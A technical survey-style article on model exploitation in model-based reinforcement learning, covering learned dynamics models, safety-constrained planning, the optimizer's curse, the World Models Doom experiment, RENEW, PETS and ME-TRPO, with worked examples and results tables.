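# Model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, and how it carries over to learned safety costs

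## Learned models, planners and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also uses its past experience to learn a model that predicts the likely next situation from the current situation and an action. It can then try out behaviour on the model instead of in the world, which greatly reduces the amount of real trial and error it needs. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) used only 17.5 seconds of experience with a real cart and pendulum to learn a controller that swings the pendulum up and balances it.

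Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a warehouse quickly. It has learned its model from a few hundred drives, all on dry concrete. Before setting off, it generates a thousand candidate sequences of steering and speed commands, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the one with the highest predicted score. One candidate cuts across a patch of spilled oil at full speed. None of the drives crossed oil, so the model predicts the same grip there as on dry concrete, and the shortcut gets the best score. The robot takes it and slides into a shelf, even though the other 999 predictions may all have been nearly right.

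Model exploitation is a failure in which optimisation settles on behaviour that scores well under the learned model because the model is wrong about it. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an optimiser that finds the places where an imperfect model is "erroneously optimistic". *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models, emphasises that high returns in the model do not carry over to the real environment. This cause is hard to establish, since a crash after a good forecast proves that the forecast was wrong but not that the search led the robot to the error.

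### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Its expected return is

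J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over chance and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps, serves as a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. In tasks of fixed length researchers often add up the rewards without a discount.

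The agent does not know p, so it learns a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A world model combines a dynamics model with learned predictions of observations, reward and, in some systems, safety cost. The reward head predicts the immediate reward, and the cost head, if there is one, predicts the immediate cost. Many world models first compress each camera image or sensor reading into a short internal vector, called the latent state, and predict how that vector will change. An imagined rollout is a trajectory that the learned model generates without interacting with the environment. The predicted return, Ĵ(π), is the average return over many imagined rollouts. The return gap, Ĵ(π) − J(π), is the predicted return minus the actual return in the environment.

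### Two uses of a learned model, and the loop around them

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, divides the uses of a model into planning and policy training. At decision time, a planner proposes action sequences from the current state, scores them with the model, executes the best one or just its first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Planning with this replanning step is called model predictive control. One popular search procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples many sequences and then shifts its sampling towards those that scored best. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this takes tens of milliseconds per decision even on parallel hardware, a noticeable delay for a moving robot.

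An agent can also use the model to train a policy before it acts. It runs the policy in imagined rollouts, adjusts it to raise the predicted return, and repeats this many times. This can involve far more simulated experience than real experience. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) collected 3,000 time steps of real experience per round on most of their tasks, then trained the policy on batches of 50,000 simulated time steps. With either use, the model has to make predictions about states that the agent's new behaviour would visit, and those can be far from the states in the data.

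Both uses run inside an outer loop. In Deisenroth and Rasmussen's system, the agent first applies random controls and records what happens. It fits a model to this data, improves its controller inside the model until the improvement stops, runs the controller once on the real machine, adds the new data to the old, and fits the model again. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that for such a loop to reach the best policy, the model must converge to the true one or to one that yields the same values.

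The loop corrects some exploitation by itself. A robot that has slid across the oil now has data about oil, so the next model will give the shortcut a lower value. Ibarz and colleagues count this among their practical remedies. But the agent has to actually make the mistake before it can learn from it, which may be acceptable for a simulated swimmer and unacceptable near people. The loop also doesn't help when the model undervalues a good plan, because the agent never tries the plan and so never collects the data that would correct the model. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct its model this way.

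### Adding a safety limit

A designer who wants a fast robot that does not hit things can subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but must then find the right weight for the penalty. If the weight is too small, collisions pay. If it is too large, the robot learns to stand still. The constrained Markov decision process, for which Ibarz and colleagues cite Altman's work of 1999, keeps the two aims apart. Each step carries a cost c(s, a) besides its reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With J_c(π) for the expected cumulative cost of a policy and C for the limit, the problem is

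maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ C.

In their own work on walking robots, Ibarz and colleagues placed such limits on the roll and pitch of the robot's body, as a rough measure of balance. They report that a constraint usually performs better than a penalty, because the safety term does not interfere with the reward while the robot stays within its limits. They also report that very tight limits restrict exploration and slow learning.

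The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes far exceed it. With a limit of C = 10, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10% has an expected cost of 10 and meets the limit. It therefore helps to count violations separately, where a violation is an episode or step in the real environment that breaks the cost limit.

The agent often has to learn the cost too. A cost head predicts the immediate cost of a state, and a cost critic estimates the total future cost from that state onwards. The cost gap is the real cost of a plan or policy minus the cost that the model predicts for it. The return gap is subtracted in the opposite order, so a positive value of either gap means the model is over-optimistic. A missed hazard is an unsafe state or plan that the learned cost scores as safe. The oil patch is a missed hazard that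 does no damage until a plan crosses it, and searching for fast routes makes a crossing more likely.

### Prediction error, compounding and selection

A return gap can arise in several ways, which discussions of model exploitation often fail to distinguish. The simplest is ordinary prediction error, where the model's next state differs somewhat from the real one. Engineers can measure this error on held-out data, and it need not favour any plan. Another is that training does not concentrate accuracy where the task needs it, because the model is trained to minimise prediction error while the agent is meant to maximise reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists this mismatch of aims separately from the exploitation of model errors, as a limitation in its own right.

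Errors also build up along an imagined rollout, because the model takes its own output as its next input. If the dynamics stretch a position error by 20% per step, one millimetre becomes 38 millimetres after 20 steps. Ibarz and colleagues note that once a robot touches something, the predicted and real trajectories can separate quickly even when each single-step error is small. Such growth is common but not inevitable. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) compares a blind policy, which ignores the simulated state, with one that reacts to it, and finds a drastic difference in the modelling errors. The reacting policy's corrections may explain this difference. If they shrink the existing error by 20% per step and the model adds a fresh millimetre each time, the total never exceeds five millimetres.

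Selection is a different mechanism, and it operates even on unbiased one-step predictions. Suppose that N plans are equally good, and that the model's score for each is the true value plus an independent random error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A planner that picks the plan with the top score overrates it on average by 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect for ordinary business decisions, where an analyst ranks projects by estimated value and the chosen one tends to disappoint. The overrating grows slowly with N. The constants that Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, use to centre the maximum grow roughly as √(2 log N), and a million plans would bring the overrating only to about 4.9.

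When all plans are equally good, this makes the planner's forecast inaccurate but doesn't lead to a worse choice. The choice can get worse when the model is more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose we add one familiar plan that is truly worth 2 and that the model scores exactly, while the N unfamiliar plans are all worth 0. A more thorough search then makes a bad choice more likely. The chance that at least one unfamiliar plan outscores the good plan is 21% with ten unfamiliar plans, 90% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand.

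| Unfamiliar plans (N) | Average overrating of their top scorer | The same, if errors correlate at 0.75 | Chance that a worthless plan beats the plan worth 2 (independent errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | over 99.9% |

The expected disappointment also shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, because a clearly better option is then chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the earlier article, replaced some faulty simulation figures but kept this finding.

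The larger simplification is treating the errors as independent. Two plans that begin with the same turn share the model's error about that turn, and a neural network tends to make similar mistakes in similar states. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average overrating is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), as the third column shows for ρ = 0.75, because the shared part of the error shifts all scores equally and doesn't affect which plan is chosen. A thousand slight variations on one route therefore give far fewer chances for an error to favour one plan than a thousand unrelated routes do. Correlation within a region can instead make overrated plans easier to find. If the model overrates grip everywhere on the oil, every plan that crosses it looks good, and the planner can find one in fewer than a thousand draws.

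Shared errors also make it unreliable to check the winning candidate by scoring it again. Kurutach and colleagues tried ending policy training when predicted performance on held-out starting states stopped improving. They found this insufficient because the same learned model "tends to make consistent mistakes". In another experiment with Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, they trained the policy against a single dynamics model and plotted the policy's predicted and real performance. By the end of the policy-optimisation step in each round, predicted performance had risen and real performance had fallen. The model stays fixed during that step, so this comparison is better evidence of exploitation than a gap between predicted and real returns alone would be. The curves do not show how much of the gap came from model errors compounding over the task's 200 steps.

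Their remedy was an ensemble of models trained separately on the same data, with one chosen at random to predict each imagined step. Performance improved as the number of models rose from one to 5, 10 and 20. Using the mean or median of the models' predictions did not prevent the overfitting on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, so the benefit seems to depend on exposing the policy to the models' disagreement. This disagreement is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Other methods turn it into an uncertainty penalty, which they subtract from the predicted reward or add to the predicted cost.

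A learned model does not always produce a large gap between predicted and actual returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that refines its actions by gradient steps. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper gives a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step as the likely reasons, but does not test this explanation. It also notes that the models for its other tasks may be less accurate.

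### The name

"Model exploitation" is a fairly recent name for an older concern. In 2011, Deisenroth and Rasmussen wrote of "model bias", the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. They pointed out that a single fitted function makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from its data, with full confidence. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues described policies that "exploit" regions with too little data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines model exploitation in terms of policies that the model and the environment rank in opposite orders. It finds no single origin for the term, but traces discussion of exploiting uncertain models back to a 1996 paper by Schneider. By its account, the phrase became established after Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained an agent inside its own learned simulation of a video game,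 and *When to Trust Your Model* by Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019).

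## World Models (2018): an agent trained in its own simulation of Doom

Take Cover is a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can only move left, move right or stay put. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and the score is the number of steps the player survives. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive games exceeds 750. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play, fitted a world model to the recordings, and trained an agent entirely in the model's imagined rollouts.

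### The simulator and the controller

An encoder compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a latent state of 64 numbers, and a decoder can approximately redraw the frame from those numbers. The redrawn frames sometimes show the wrong number of monsters.

The dynamics model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory, its hidden state, from one step to the next. It uses this memory, the current latent state and the action to predict the probability that the player has died and a probability distribution for the next latent state. This distribution is a weighted mixture of five bell curves. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, because one curve can represent a new fireball and another its absence. To continue an imagined game, the program draws a latent state from the mixture and feeds it back in as the next input. The game ends when the predicted probability of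 death exceeds 50%, so the simulated player receives no penalty for a predicted 40% risk of death. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than drawing the death at random.

The controller, the agent's policy, has only 1,088 adjustable weights, one for each of the 64 latent numbers and each of the 1,024 numbers in the network's memory. It uses the weighted sum of these numbers to choose between moving left, moving right and staying put. An evolutionary search sets the weights. Each round tests 64 candidate controllers in 16 imagined games apiece, then samples new candidates closer to those that survived longest on average. According to Ha's guide to the released code, *world models experiments* (2018), 200 rounds give decent results. That amounts to 204,800 imagined games, about twenty times the number of recorded real games.

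### Fireballs that never formed

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from shooting a single fireball during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. These movements have no such effect in the real game. This is more direct evidence of exploitation than a gap between simulated and real returns, because a viewer can watch the controller exploit a specific error in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber do not report how often this happened or how that controller performed in the real game.

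Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the model was easy to exploit. First, it had learned only from random play, so a trained controller could reach situations for which the model had little or no data. Second, the controller could access the model's hidden state, which they compare to having access to a game engine's internal memory. In the imagined game, the hidden state determines what happens next, and each action changes it. When the pattern that precedes a fireball appears in the hidden state, the controller can therefore make whatever movement removes that pattern. In the real game, the network still updates its hidden state from the incoming frames, but the game engine moves the fireballs, so changing the hidden state doesn't affect them.

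Removing this access might have prevented the exploitation, but the memory is also useful. On a separate car-racing task, where the controller trained on the real track, its average score fell from 906 to 632 when it received only the latent state. Ha and Schmidhuber report no such comparison for Doom.

### The effect of sampling temperature

Their remedy was to make the simulation more random. They took the method from Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, where a parameter called the temperature, τ, controls how varied the generated drawings are. If w is the weight of one curve in the mixture and σ² its variance, the program replaces them with

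w^(1/τ) ÷ (the sum of all the weights after the same change) and τσ².

At τ = 1 the model's prediction is unchanged. Raising τ makes unlikely outcomes more probable and widens the curves, and lowering it does the opposite. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The last column shows the return gap, calculated from their averages.

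| Temperature τ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

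A simplified example shows what went wrong at low temperatures. Suppose at some step the model gives 95% weight to "nothing new" and 5% to "a fireball forms". At τ = 0.5 the chance of a fireball drops to 0.28%, and at τ = 0.1 it drops to less than one in a trillion. The most likely outcome at almost every step is that no fireball forms, so a nearly deterministic model repeats that outcome until the game ends. A real fireball affects several latent numbers at once, which may explain why even τ = 0.5 gave almost perfect imagined scores.

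Ha and Schmidhuber report that at τ = 0.1 the monsters did not shoot, whatever the agent did. Every controller therefore survived, so the search could not select for dodging. In the real game, the resulting controller faced fireballs, which it had never had to avoid. It survived 193 steps on average, compared with 210 for random movement, but survival times varied so much between games that 100 games are too few to show it was worse than random.

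The largest return gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence of exploitation, because an agent does not need to find a flaw that rewards all behaviour equally. The gap of 277 steps at τ = 1 is a better candidate for exploitation. The simulated monsters did shoot at that setting, so the controller could survive either by dodging or by using the model's errors.

Added randomness makes the second option less reliable. To extinguish a fireball, the controller has to steer the model's memory into a particular state, and with more noise the same movements lead to different states. The model may also sample the outcome with a fireball despite the manoeuvre. Each candidate's score is an average over 16 games, so dodging, which works in more games, scores higher than a trick that works in only a few. But a higher temperature also produces more fireballs, which gives the controller more practice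 at dodging. In the example above, the chance of a fireball rises from 5% to 7.2% at τ = 1.15. A count of extinguished fireballs at each temperature could separate the two explanations, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not report one.

Too much randomness also harms training. Simulated fireballs swerve unpredictably, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Survival depends more on luck, so each score is a less reliable guide for the search. At τ = 1.30 the real score fell to 753, barely above the threshold for solving the task. The scores also varied much less from game to game, which Ha and Schmidhuber attribute to a less risky strategy.

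*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, describes the temperature as a control over the trade-off between realism and exploitability. The setting with the highest score inside the model, τ = 0.10, had the worst result in the real game, so finding a good setting required testing there.

### Later tests of the same idea

*Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) independently reproduced only part of the table. A controller trained in an ordinary world model of Take Cover averaged 849 steps over 1,000 real games, close to the 868 at τ = 1, but Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce the temperature results. They added randomness with dropout, which switches off a new random selection of the dynamics network's units at every imagined step. This raised real survival to 933 steps, even though dropout made the model's predictions less accurate.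 The network had to train with dropout as well. When they applied it only during the imagined games, survival fell to 339 steps.

They also tried plain noise on a car-racing task, training the controller entirely inside the model. A little noise in the latent state raised the real score from 399 to 455, and noise with a hundred times the variance lowered it to 147. The Doom table shows a similar rise and fall. Ensembles, such as the one Kurutach and colleagues used, are another source of randomness.

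The mismatch between imagined and real scores has also appeared in a much larger game. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy for a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The imagined episodes lasted 1,400 steps, whereas Dreamer and similar agents usually imagine 15 to 20. In two training runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 real wins in 60 games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During one collapse, real wins correlated only weakly with imagined reward (r = 0.23) but strongly with kills in the real game (r = 0.84), because the policy was learning to stop fighting. Kieto attributes this to the model giving too much reward for safe play, combined with a penalty for dying.

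Ha and Schmidhuber recommended repeated rounds of data collection for harder tasks, where random play reaches only part of the world. Kieto's results support this. The model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on its training data, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final policy. Retraining the model on the policy's own games, with no other change to the training method, raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points. A penalty for moving too far from an earlier policy that did well in real games prevented the collapse. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the opponent it trained against also fails to win against a copy of itself.

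### Repairing the dynamics with human preferences

*RENEW*, published in July 2026, proposes to correct the model without collecting new demonstrations. An annotator compares two short imagined trajectories and picks the more physically realistic one. Someone who can't play a game well may still see at once that a fireball should not vanish or that a robot should not pass through a wall. Annotators judge realism rather than success at the task because they might otherwise prefer the robot that took the shortcut through the wall.

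The training rule adapts a standard model of pairwise choice. For a trajectory segment x, let ℓ(x) be the sum of the log-probabilities that the dynamics model assigns to its transitions. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers segment A to segment B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

If A is three times as likely as B under the model, the formula gives a 75% chance that the annotator will choose A. If the annotator chooses B, training makes B more likely relative to A. The annotator's choices therefore train the dynamics directly, whereas learning from human feedback usually trains a reward model.

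A single choice reveals little about a whole transition function. In a first test on four small puzzle games, the method needed about a million answers to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore concentrates its questions on starting states where an ensemble of models disagrees most, and remeasures the disagreement after each round of training. With 100,000 answers, this targeting halved the final prediction error on a small sliding-tile puzzle compared with evenly spread questions. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the original model, while evenly spread questions made it worse.

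The main repair test used mazes. Each model in the ensemble learned from 500 transitions and then received corrections from 1,600 answers. The table gives the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Evenly spread questions | *RENEW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
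| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW's advantage only partly carried over to two simple control tasks with continuous states. When each question compared two candidate transitions, evenly spread questions gave lower errors than RENEW on both tasks. With eight candidates, RENEW did better than evenly spread questions, but its error on both tasks was higher than with two candidates.

The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true next state and always chose the closer prediction, which is a far more precise judgement than a person could make by eye. The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not train a policy in the repaired model and compare its imagined and real returns, so they do not show whether the repair reduced exploitation. Errors on which all the models in the ensemble agree would also prompt few questions.

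The Doom experiment suggests that comparing single transitions, as each question in the tests did, could miss some errors. A fireball that fades over several frames might look acceptable at every step, and the missing fireballs at low temperature would be even harder to catch, since any one moment without a new fireball is realistic. *RENEW* acknowledges that some environments may need longer segments. The method also corrects only the dynamics, so comparing physical realism will not reveal when a model predicts the next state correctly but gives it too high a reward.

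## PETS (2018): planning with an ensemble of learned dynamics models

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) estimates from the data how uncertain each prediction is, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber set the randomness of their simulator by hand, with one temperature for every situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) tested PETS on simulated machines: a cart that swings up a pole, a seven-jointed arm that reaches for a point or pushes an object, and Half Cheetah, which earns reward mainly for running fast. The agent learns a dynamics model, computes the reward of each predicted state from a known formula, and searches for a new plan before every action instead of training a policy. On Half Cheetah, it matched two leading model-free methods, with 8 times less data than Soft Actor-Critic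 and 125 times less than PPO.

### How PETS chooses an action

Each network in PETS takes the current state and action and outputs, for every state variable, a mean μ and a variance σ² for the change over the next step. If y is the change that really occurred, training minimises the sum of

(y − μ)² / σ² + log σ²

over the recorded transitions. Suppose the best available prediction still misses by about 2. A variance of 1 then gives a loss of 4.0, a variance of 4 gives 2.4 and a variance of 16 gives 3.0, so training moves the variance towards the typical squared error. The variance represents randomness in the environment itself, known as aleatoric uncertainty. Noisy transitions have less influence on the fit, because the loss divides their errors by a larger variance. This guards against mistaking noise for a regularity.

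The predicted variance is unreliable far from the training data. The loss doesn't constrain it there, and Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode. They kept it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data. But a network trained only on dry concrete could still predict a small variance on oil, so PETS needs another way to detect missing data.

An ensemble of five networks provides that sign. Each network trains on its own sample of the recorded transitions, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set, so each sample leaves out about 37% of them. The networks' predictions tend to be similar near the data and to differ far from it, where training does not determine them.

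Trajectory sampling carries both kinds of uncertainty through an imagined rollout. PETS starts with 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step of a candidate plan, one of the networks predicts a distribution for a particle's next state, and the program draws the state from it. In a variant called TS1 the particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, and in TS∞ it keeps the same network throughout. The plan's score is the total reward averaged over the P = 20 particles:

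score = (1/P) Σₚ Σₜ r(state of particle p at step t, action at step t).

The particles also offer some protection against planning too far ahead. As they drift apart, the average reward at later steps depends less on the chosen actions, so steps the model cannot predict have little effect on which actions the search selects. On Half Cheetah, deterministic models performed poorly with a long planning horizon, while probabilistic models were robust to it.

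The cross-entropy method searches for the plan with the best score. In the usual settings for Half Cheetah, listed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), a plan sets six joint torques at each of 30 steps. The method keeps a mean and a variance for each of these 180 numbers.

1. Draw 500 candidate plans from the current means and variances.
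2. Score each candidate with the particles.
3. Keep the 50 best candidates, called the elites.
4. Reset the means and variances to fit the elites.
5. After five such rounds, execute only the first action of the resulting plan.

With 20 particles, choosing a single action this way takes 1.5 million one-step predictions. A constrained version of the method also uses predicted safety cost to pick the elites.

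To test the search separately from the learned model, Chua and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method on the simulator's true dynamics. It earned far more reward than random search when both evaluated 2,500 candidates. The cross-entropy method therefore makes the planner less likely to miss good plans, but it does not correct errors in the model. If those errors make some plans look better than they are, these plans are likely to be among the elites, and the next round will sample more plans like them.

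Replanning after every action keeps prediction errors from building up during execution, because every plan starts from a measured state. But the agent searches again at each of the 1,000 steps in a Half Cheetah episode, and each search can choose an overrated first action. Retraining the networks after every episode removes some of these errors.

### Averaging does not penalise disagreement

The score contains no uncertainty penalty. Suppose a safe plan scores 6 under all five networks, while a shortcut scores 30 under one network and 1 under the other four. The shortcut averages 6.8, so PETS chooses it. Subtracting one standard deviation across the networks (11.6 for the shortcut, 0 for the safe plan) would reverse the choice. Later methods such as MOPO subtract a similar penalty from the reward. Chua and colleagues note that TS∞ makes it possible to separate disagreement among the networks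 from noise, but they suggest using this to direct exploration, which would draw the agent towards uncertain states.

Averaging does reduce the error that selection picks out. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, the winning score was too high by 3.24 on average. If five networks made fully independent errors about the same plan, averaging would cut the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 1/√5, or 0.45, and the overrating would fall to 1.45. But networks that learn from overlapping data make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two networks about the same plan have correlation c, the standard deviation of the average is

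√(c + (1 − c)/5).

At c = 0.75 the overrating falls only to 2.90. It would still be 2.81 with an unlimited number of networks, because an error that all the networks share enters the score in full.

The spread of the particles can lower a plan's score, depending on the reward. If a robot has to pass through a narrow gap, some particles miss it and pull the average down, which acts like a penalty. Half Cheetah's reward rises in proportion to speed, so a particle that runs two metres per second too fast cancels one that runs two metres per second too slowly, and the spread leaves the score unchanged.

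### How much the ensemble contributes

Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model. Probabilistic ensembles performed best, followed by single probabilistic networks, ensembles of deterministic networks and single deterministic networks. The probabilistic ensemble came first on every task except cart-pole. How the planner passed uncertainty from step to step mattered much less than the choice of model. The paper's main learning curves plot the highest reward seen so far, which cannot fall, so they would not show a temporary collapse caused by exploitation.

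In an independent study, *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) compared random search with an ordinary learned model, random search with the PETS ensemble, and the cross-entropy method (CEM) with the PETS ensemble. They also ran both search methods on the true dynamics. The table gives average returns over four runs. The agents with learned models had 200,000 steps of real experience.

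| Task | Ordinary model, random search | PETS model, random search | PETS model, CEM | True dynamics, random search | True dynamics, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | −5 | −72 | 13 | 3 | 14 |
| Half Cheetah | 421 | 967 | 2,795 | 816 | 14,777 |
| Hopper (one leg) | −2,492 | −1,470 | 1,125 | −2,467 | 3,232 |
| Ant (four legs) | 536 | 1,852 | 1,166 | 2,709 | 12,115 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | −2,060 | 313 | 260 | −1,641 | 7,720 |
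| SlimHumanoid | −99 | 2,055 | 1,472 | 8,074 | 45,980 |

When both models used random sampling for the search, the PETS ensemble beat the ordinary model on all five running and hopping tasks but did worse on Acrobot and several other simple tasks. The PETS model adds both probabilistic outputs and an ensemble, so this comparison can't show which helped.

Other work suggests that some of the benefit comes from how the networks are trained. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) trained a single probabilistic network for at least 100 passes over the data after each episode, compared with five in PETS. It performed almost as well as PETS in the early episodes. They planned using only the network's mean prediction, but found that training it to predict variance too made learning more stable. Lambert and colleagues found a similar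 advantage on the cart-pole task, where deterministic models, whether single networks or ensembles, never reached full performance and probabilistic ones did better.

*Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (2021) supports the same conclusion. Planning with only the mean of a probabilistic model gave consistently better results than sampling from it, although the difference was not statistically significant. The variance may therefore help more by improving training than by making the planner cautious. Training each network on a different sample of the data seemed to speed up learning when data were scarce, so the ensemble may help most early on.

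### ME-TRPO: using the ensemble to decide when to stop

ME-TRPO, the ensemble method that Kurutach and colleagues published a few months before PETS, trains a policy and uses the ensemble to decide when to stop training and return to the real environment. The networks in the ensemble differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training data.

After every five policy updates, the program runs the new policy in each network and calculates the share of networks in which its predicted return has improved. Kurutach and colleagues continue training while this share exceeds 70%, which with five networks means at least four. If the share stays too low for 25 updates, training stops and the agent collects new data. A policy that gains by exploiting one network's error will usually fail this test because it does not improve in the others, but the test will not catch an error common to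 all five.

Kurutach and colleagues found that training for a fixed number of updates worked well only if they chose the right number. Checking performance in the real environment was not the best stopping rule either. It stopped training too cautiously, so the agent explored less and the dynamics model had worse data to learn from. Some over-optimisation inside the model can therefore help, as long as mistakes in the real environment do little harm.

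Experiments with ME-TRPO and PETS gave different results on whether to switch networks during a rollout. In ME-TRPO, the policy could overfit to one or more networks if each episode used only one, and switching at every step was the most robust choice. In PETS, the choice between keeping one network (TS∞) and switching at every step (TS1) had little effect. The difference may be due to the amount of optimisation. ME-TRPO updates a policy many times against the same networks, whereas PETS searches for five rounds and then observes the real state again.

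Replanning also seems to help when observations are noisy. Wang and colleagues added sensor noise to Half Cheetah, which reduced the return of PETS by 33% and that of ME-TRPO by 82%. They saw similar drops in other methods that train a policy in the model, but one such method was very robust, so replanning is probably not the whole explanation.

### What happens when the search gets stronger

If a planner exploits errors in its model, a better search should sometimes lead to worse real behaviour. The benchmark table may show this on Ant, where the cross-entropy method earned more than four times as much reward as random search with the true dynamics, but about a third less with the PETS model. The same reversal appears on SlimHumanoid and Walker2D, although there the difference between the two searches with the learned model is small compared with the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues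 conclude that complex tasks need a more capable planner. Given the results with the true dynamics, another possible explanation is that the better search also found more of the model's errors. However, each search collected its own training data, so the learned models differed too.

More data did not bring PETS up to the true-dynamics result. After a million steps, it averaged 2,876 on Half Cheetah, almost the same as after 200,000. Wang and colleagues call this the dynamics bottleneck, and suggest that errors accumulate over predicted steps and that the agent gets stuck collecting data around mediocre behaviour. The difference from the true-dynamics result measures the performance lost by using an imperfect model, but exploitation is only one possible cause of that loss. The score at which PETS levels off also varies with the implementation. Boney and colleagues' version averaged 10,955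 after 300 episodes, or 300,000 steps.

In a cleaner test, Boney and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and changed only the search. They compare planning in a learned model to an adversarial attack, which adjusts a neural network's input until the network produces a chosen wrong output. A more efficient search should make the attack more effective. They ran five episodes with each of three PETS models of Half Cheetah. Planning with the cross-entropy method produced the score of 10,955 just mentioned. Adam, an optimiser that improves a plan by following gradients through the model, failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states.

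They also plotted predicted and real rewards for individual plans executed without replanning. The predicted rewards diverged from the real ones on Half Cheetah, most visibly with Adam. This problem did not appear on the cart and pole, because that model was already very accurate after a few episodes.

Their remedy was a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded states and actions. It restores familiar inputs well and changes unfamiliar ones a lot. The planner therefore maximises

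predicted return − α Σₜ ‖g(xₜ) − xₜ‖²,

where xₜ is a short stretch of the plan with its predicted states, g(xₜ) is the autoencoder's output, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, g(x) − x points towards more probable data, so the penalty steers the plan back to situations that the dynamics model has seen. With it, Adam earned 12,796 on Half Cheetah and the cross-entropy method 12,967. Adam's recovery is clear. The 18% gain for the cross-entropy method is less certain, as returns varied by around 3,000 across only 15 episodes.

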